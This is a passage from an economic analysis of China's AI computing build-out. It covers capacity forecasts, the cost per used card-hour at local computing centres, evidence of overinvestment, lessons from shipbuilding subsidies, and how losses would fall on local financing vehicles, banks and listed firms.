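The third path assumes that China buys three million H200s twice by 2030. This would require the US and Chinese governments to change course, since Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and Beijing had already restricted their import. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips have a peak of about 3,000 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, more than China's entire official capacity in September.

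The second path is the most likely for total capacity, though forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2025 the research firm IDC expected China to reach 2,782 EFLOPS in 2028, according to Tao. The official count was already within 7 percent of that by September 2026.

How much of the capacity a single developer can use matters as much as total output, and is harder to predict. A developer with 10 percent of the capacity on the first path could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days. That is more than the largest run on the second path, even though the country would have about a third less computing on the first. Beijing's plans for clusters of 100,000 accelerators would help concentrate capacity, but hundreds of separate local centres with chips from a dozen makers keep it dispersed.

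## Is China overinvesting, and who would bear the losses?

China is probably overinvesting in small local computing centres, but it shows little sign of having too many large clusters with good chips. Local state companies and the shareholders of small listed firms would bear most of the losses. Individual cities could suffer badly, but the computing that local state companies own today is worth, by a rough estimate, no more than half a percent of what local governments owe nationwide.

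### Three tests of one cluster

A computing centre is commercially justified if its owner recovers the full cost from customers. It is economically justified if the country gains more than it spends, counting benefits to customers beyond the price they pay and lessons other companies can use. Subsidies don't count as a gain because they only move money from taxpayers to operators or users. A centre that meets neither standard can still be justified on security grounds if the state values a domestic supply of computing enough to accept the remaining loss.

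Suppose a state telecom operator runs 10,000 Huawei accelerators at a cost of 900 million yuan a year, including depreciation.

| Test | Yearly gains (million yuan) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 600 in rent | Fails by 300 |
| Economic | 600 in rent, 150 in extra value to customers, 50 in software fixes that others can use | Fails by 100 |
| Security | The same 800, plus 300 in expected protection | Passes by 200 |

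The last 300 million yuan assumes a 10 percent chance each year that China loses access to foreign chips, in which case the cluster would keep services worth 3 billion yuan running. If the chance is below about 3 percent, the cluster fails the security test too. The US rule of November 2026 makes 10 percent look reasonable, but nobody can calculate the probability, so officials can cite security to justify almost any loss.

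The cluster must also be able to take over the work. A centre full of domestic chips offers little protection if developers can't use them. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang touched on this in May 2026 when he called for domestic hardware and software to move from "usable" to "highly effective", Xinhua reported.

### What a used card-hour costs

The half-empty centre in western China with about 1,000 accelerators costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, according to 心智观察所, which credits *Science and Technology Daily*. Suppose it has installed 500 cards and they work 30 percent of the time:

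500 × 8,760 hours × 0.3 = 1.314 million card-hours

30 million yuan ÷ 1.314 million = 23 yuan per used card-hour

If all 1,000 cards worked 90 percent of the time, the same 30 million yuan would come to 3.8 yuan per card-hour. Busy cards use more electricity, but this changes the result only a little, because even if every card drew 2 kilowatts all year, including cooling, the power would cost about 6 million yuan at Ulanqab's price. Most of the 30 million must go on staff, maintenance, rent and network connections, or possibly on depreciation. If it includes depreciation, the totals below count part of the purchase cost twice.

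心智观察所 gives no purchase price, but the centre in Jiashan, Zhejiang, is a rough guide to costs. Its 5 billion yuan works out to about 330,000 yuan per PFLOPS if it covers only the 15,000 PFLOPS already open, or 170,000 yuan if it also covers the planned doubling that Frank Chen reports. The table uses 200,000 yuan per card, including the card's share of the servers and building, and leaves out interest.

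How long the cards last matters just as much. Nvidia now releases new chips about every 12 months instead of every 18 to 24, and 科技四少 relays a warning that AI equipment may soon have to be written off within two years. However, Guo reports high resale prices for some five-year-old cards, though only for the most sought-after models.

| Costs included | Half the cards installed, 30% use (yuan per used card-hour) | All cards installed, 90% use (yuan per used card-hour) |
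|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | 23 | 3.8 |
| With cards that last 5 years | 38 | 9 |
| With cards that last 3 years | 48 | 12 |
| With cards that last 2 years | 61 | 16 |

DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at the full speed of an Nvidia A100. A small western centre would probably get less, since it faces a price war and may have slower cards. Even at 18 yuan, the half-empty centre would take in only 24 million yuan a year. It would lose 6 million yuan a year before counting the cost of its machines, so closing it would save money unless most of its costs are fixed by contract. The busy centre would make a profit even if its cards lasted only two years.

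With all 1,000 cards installed and a five-year life, total costs are 70 million yuan a year. The centre breaks even at 44 percent use if it earns 18 yuan per card-hour, and at 70 percent if it earns 11.4 yuan. 科技四少 reports that small western operators lose money below 70 percent use, so the assumptions are at least realistic. If the cards last only three years, the centre would need 97 percent use to break even at the lower price, which no operator can expect.

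Guo estimates that large clusters take six to eight years to pay back their cost, with a high risk of losses in the first two or three. Owners commonly write off accelerators over five years, so these projects recover their cost only if the chips keep earning money after that, perhaps by running smaller models once newer chips take over the training.

Reported losses need the same kind of check. 赛格大道 describes an unnamed park in western China that built a new hall for 100,000 domestic cards. The hall is less than 20 percent full, and the park loses tens of millions of yuan a year. But even 15,000 cards, at 200,000 yuan each, would depreciate by 600 million yuan a year over five years. Either the park owns little more than the building, or its reported loss leaves out most of the depreciation.

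### The case that China is building too much

Xi Jinping has warned about excess more than once, without calling for a stop to building. In July 2025 he cautioned against too much local government investment in AI, according to an August 2025 report in Fortune. In Ulanqab on 16 October 2026 he warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions, The Korea Times reports. On the same visit he asked for follow-up projects to be finished on schedule, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026), a release from the state broadcaster.

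*Study Times* was blunter on 25 November. Its commentary, in the longer version carried by etnet, said many localities had rushed to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry before considering who would use the computing. It warned that centres that never find customers could put lasting pressure on the cash flow and debts of local state companies, and even create financial risk. Officials will take criticism from a Party School newspaper seriously, but the commentary gave no count of failed centres and predicted that the industry would keep growing.

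A day later, Yicai tried to explain the rush in an editorial, *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026). Local governments gain tax revenue, retained profits and a higher GDP figure from a computing centre. Local state companies then finance it with debt, as they would a toll road with steady income. But nobody knows which chips or services customers will want in five years, so many private owners write off their equipment faster. Xuchang's 15-year bonds fit the editorial's description.

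Local plans suggest considerable duplication. 赛格大道 cites a count by Yicai's urban research institute that found 119 cities naming AI in their new five-year plans and 113 naming chips. China has 293 prefecture-level cities, so about four in ten named each industry. There were already 458 tenders related to computing centres in 2024, and one county in Shandong, Dong'e, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Few of these places can have enough local demand, though some of the projects may never be built.

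Several listed companies have already lost money. 科技四少 reports the following cases:

- Sinnet (光环新网), a data centre and cloud company, lost about 759 million yuan in 2025 after opening a record 26,000 racks. Only about 60 percent of its racks were occupied.
- Aurora (奥瑞德) wrote off its whole investment in a computing company that had suspended operations.
- Pingzhi Information (平治信息), a digital reading company that moved into computing, announced nine successful bids but signed formal contracts for only three. It expected to lose 130 to 190 million yuan in 2025.

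Computing is not to blame for all of this. Pingzhi's revenue had been falling since 2021, two years before it bought its server business, and Sinnet also runs ordinary data centres. A broader survey by Xinhua Finance is more telling. It found that gross margins fell at 59 of 99 listed companies associated with computing rental in the third quarter of 2025. (科技四少 gives the share as 56.6 percent, which would be 56 companies.)

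In its commentary comparing AI centres with property, Caixin Global calls the hoped-for cycle of investment, growth and public revenue a mirage. It argues that the two differ in the jobs they create, the spending they encourage and whether they can pay for themselves. Ulanqab's low estimate of data centre employment supports the point about jobs. Hu Rong, who chairs Wuhu's city-owned big data company, has similarly warned against treating GPUs like houses, because they don't gain value with time. Most accelerators left idle for five years won't sell at a good price, though a flat left empty that long may.

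### The case for building early

Demand may catch up with capacity. If a centre takes two or three years to build and demand for computing doubles every year, a developer who plans for current demand will open with a quarter or less of the capacity customers want. Buyers who waited in 2026 also paid more for Huawei's chips. But growing demand only helps centres that can serve it, and a half-empty centre with unsuitable cards becomes less attractive with each new generation of chips.

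Buildings and power connections keep their value much better than servers do. Suppose a centre costs 1 billion yuan, with 700 million for servers that last five years and 300 million for a building and power supply that last twenty. If it stands empty for its first five years, the servers lose all 700 million, but the building and power supply lose only 75 million. A developer unsure of demand should therefore secure the site and power early and buy the chips late. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* also argues that the unused centres are not necessarily a sunk cost. However, a building can be used for later chips only if it can hold modern AI racks, and many older ones can't.

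A centre that loses money can still be useful to its customers. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (People's Daily, 2025) describes a healthcare company in Beijing that ran an AI job in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining its own servers would typically have cost more than 2 million. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the company could have used its own servers for other jobs too. But if the machines in Ningxia would otherwise have been idle, the job cost the country little more than the electricity it used.

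The same article quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as saying that every yuan invested in computing adds 3 to 4 yuan to GDP. The article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or what period it covers, so the figure can't establish that the investment is worthwhile. GDP also includes construction spending, whether or not anyone uses the finished centres. Even if the average is right, it is weak evidence of what a second centre in the same county would add.

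Orders also help Chinese chipmakers learn. Factories can improve yields by making more chips, and engineers find software faults when customers run real work. Other owners of Huawei's 950DT can now benefit from the code DeepSeek published. Chipmakers learn much less from idle cards. A centre that buys a minor brand to meet a domestic-content rule may also delay agreement on common software.

### What earlier industrial policy cost

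The best study of a comparable Chinese programme is about shipbuilding. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. The government did not publish its subsidies, so they inferred the amounts by comparing shipyards' costs before and after the policies began and, where possible, with costs in other countries. They then simulated the industry with and without each type of support.

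China's support for its shipbuilders totalled an estimated 624 billion yuan in 2000 prices. Between 2006 and 2013 the support raised investment by 140 percent, the entry of new shipyards by 120 percent and China's world market share by more than 40 percent. But for every 100 yuan of subsidy, Chinese shipyards gained only 18 yuan in lifetime profit. About 70 percent of the expansion came at the expense of Japan and South Korea.

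| Type of support | Amount (billion yuan) | Example | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | Cheap land for new shipyards | Wasteful, because it attracted small, inefficient yards |
| Production | 156 | Cheap steel, loans to buyers | Justifiable if the aim is more sales |
| Investment | 37 | Low-interest loans for equipment | Justifiable if the aim is more sales |

Much of the local support for AI computing resembles the entry subsidies in shipbuilding, because cheap land and construction grants help a new operator to open regardless of its quality. Compute vouchers are closer to loans for ship buyers, because they depend on a sale. Support for shipbuilding also worked better once the government began to choose recipients by performance, although it favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones. The support would have raised long-term profits almost twice as effectively if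 the government had spent more in downturns, rather than spending heavily in the boom, when expansion was most expensive.

Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that shipyards learned from one another's production, though such learning is a common argument for subsidies. They did find possible gains outside the industry. The additional ships lowered freight rates by about 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, against subsidies of $11.3 billion a year. These amounts can't be compared directly, because extra trade is not the same as extra income. Yards that built both commercial and military ships also increased their military output severalfold, but the data on this are limited. Shipbuilding may therefore be an earlier case in which subsidies were justified on security grounds but not commercially.

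The costs for the whole economy are also large. In *Industrial Policy in China*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. They also estimate that industrial policy lowers productivity by about 1.2 percent by steering labour and capital to the wrong companies. In a column republished by NewsDay as *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, they attribute part of the cost to local governments competing to subsidise the same national priorities. The estimates cover all favoured industries, so they can't show whether computing does better or worse than average.

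AI computing differs from shipbuilding in several ways. Most customers for China's computing centres are Chinese, whereas part of the benefit of cheap Chinese ships went to foreign shipping companies. Demand for computing is still rising, while demand for ships collapsed after 2008. AI firms can also learn from code that DeepSeek has published, and shipbuilding lacked this kind of shared learning.

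But accelerators lose value far faster than shipyards do. They are also scarce, whereas China had plenty of the steel that subsidised shipyards wasted. When a local centre buys cards and leaves them idle, the loss can be greater than the purchase price, because a developer with a waiting list could have used the memory and factory capacity that went into making them.

### Who would pay

The owners of the computing capacity would bear any losses first. According to Guo's figures, the three state telecom operators have 28 percent of the market, public cloud companies 25 percent and specialist computing firms 22 percent. That leaves about a quarter for companies owned by local governments, which are among the weakest operators.

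Local government financing vehicles have little money to absorb losses. Yuekai Securities (2026) found that their profits fell 22.7 percent in 2025, the fourth straight annual fall. The median vehicle earned only 0.3 percent on its assets. At that rate, a vehicle with 10 billion yuan in assets makes 30 million yuan a year, as much as the western centre costs to run. The median vehicle also held only 35 yuan in cash for every 100 yuan of debt due within a year, so it would probably have to borrow to cover a loss.

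The bank then has to decide whether to lend more. Yuekai attributes much of the recent improvement in vehicles' financing to banks that refinanced loans, extended them or cut the interest. Banks can lose money this way without recording a default, because they wait longer and earn less. Some have become more reluctant, and Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that banks don't want to deal with some of the vehicles' expensive, non-compliant debt. In a project like Xuchang's, the bank is repaid after the bondholders, so it would be the first lender to lose money.

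If the bank refuses, the local government can pay from its budget or let its company default. Beijing has spent two years trying to avoid this choice. Local governments had taken on hidden debt outside their official budgets, mostly through financing vehicles. This debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Caixin's *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years* (2026). Most of the reduction came from replacing hidden debt with official bonds. Local governments' official debt rose by 7.29 trillion yuan in 2025 to 54.82 trillion, according to Chen Yikan's *China's Local Gov't Debt Remains Controllable Despite Growing 15% in 2025* (2026).

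| End of | Hidden debt (trillion yuan) | Official local debt (trillion yuan) | Total (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.5 | 47.5 | 58.0 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 54.8 | 61.3 |

Exchanging hidden debt for official bonds helps because official bonds carry lower interest, and the special-purpose bonds that replaced hidden debt run for 19.8 years on average, according to *五年化债行至中途 地方隐债处置迎新部署* (贺, 2026). But the exchange also makes taxpayers openly responsible for debts on which creditors might otherwise have had to share the losses.

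The official total for hidden debt has fallen, but it excludes some of what local government financing vehicles owe. The number of companies on the official list of these vehicles fell 71 percent between March 2023 and September 2025, according to Chen Yikan's *China Shuts Over 70% of Local Gov't Financing Vehicles in Hidden Debt Cleanup* (2025), but many of the companies removed still have commercial debts. Yuekai puts the debt closely tied to government credit at about 36 trillion yuan, a figure that overlaps with hidden debt. Borrowing for a new computing centre could add to this debt without appearing in the official hidden total.

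The sums at risk in computing are small by comparison. A quarter of China's 2,592 EFLOPS is about 650 EFLOPS, which would cost 110 billion yuan at Jiashan's unit cost, or 300 billion at Epoch AI's higher estimate for the VNET campus in Ulanqab. Even if all of it became worthless, the loss would be at most 5 percent of hidden debt and half a percent of the 61.3 trillion yuan total. These figures are rough, because Guo does not explain how he measures market share and older centres cost different amounts. Future losses could be larger. If a quarter of the next 4 trillion yuan of investment went to local state companies and half of that failed, they would lose 500 billion yuan.

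Other owners can absorb larger losses. Guo reports that the telecom operators make a profit on computing overall, and that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130 percent in the first half of 2026. If their new clusters earn less than expected, the state and their other shareholders will receive smaller dividends. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance mostly risk their own investors' money.

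Small listed companies are more exposed. Hongjing Technology (宏景科技), which used to build "smart city" systems, started a computing business in 2023. By the first half of 2025 that business provided 91 percent of the company's revenue, but its gross margin had fallen from 19.6 to 11.8 percent, according to the auditor's reply to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2025). Hongjing was asking investors for new capital at the time. The company rents out its own servers and also sublets machines it rents from others. If a customer leaves, a company that sublets may still have to pay the machines' owner, so it can bear the loss when another company's machines sit idle.

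Chipmakers' shareholders would lose money even if they owned no centres, because a slowdown in building would mean fewer chip orders. Investors have priced Cambricon for years of rapid growth, so even a modest cut in purchases could cause its shareholders paper losses greater than the combined value of all the local centres.

### Will the limits on building work?

In August 2025 the NDRC promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", Fortune reported. In October 2025 it said that new large or very large data centres should in principle be built only in the national hubs, according to 科技四少. It also encouraged small, scattered and inefficient sites to merge into larger ones. In July 2026 it urged builders to match projects to demand.

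The restriction on large centres doesn't cover many of the projects that are likely to fail. Chinese planners usually call a data centre large if it has at least 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 MW. A centre with 1,000 accelerators needs about 2 MW, so a county can still build one. Shatian and Jiashan are in regions with a hub, so the rule may not stop their projects either. Local governments also already have ways to get round central controls.

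Many of the half-used data centres are in western China, where Beijing encouraged companies to build. Irene and Nick, in ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (2026), argue that Beijing is now backing away from its promise to move data centres west. If they are right, some owners there will have followed a policy that changed before they recovered their costs.

Occupancy targets are also a weak measure of demand. According to Sixth Tone, the NDRC set a goal of getting at least 60 percent of the country's data centres online by the end of the year. If officials measure this by rack occupancy, an operator can meet the goal with machines that nobody rents.

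Tighter credit will probably restrain local building more than any of these rules. Beijing wants to clear the remaining hidden debt and close the list of financing vehicles by the end of June 2027, Caixin reports, and investors are already lending the vehicles less. But tight credit also stops good projects, and it doesn't affect cities that can still issue special-purpose bonds. For those cities, officials could release bond money only after customers have signed contracts for a fixed share of the card-hours, a rule that would have required Xuchang to find customers first.
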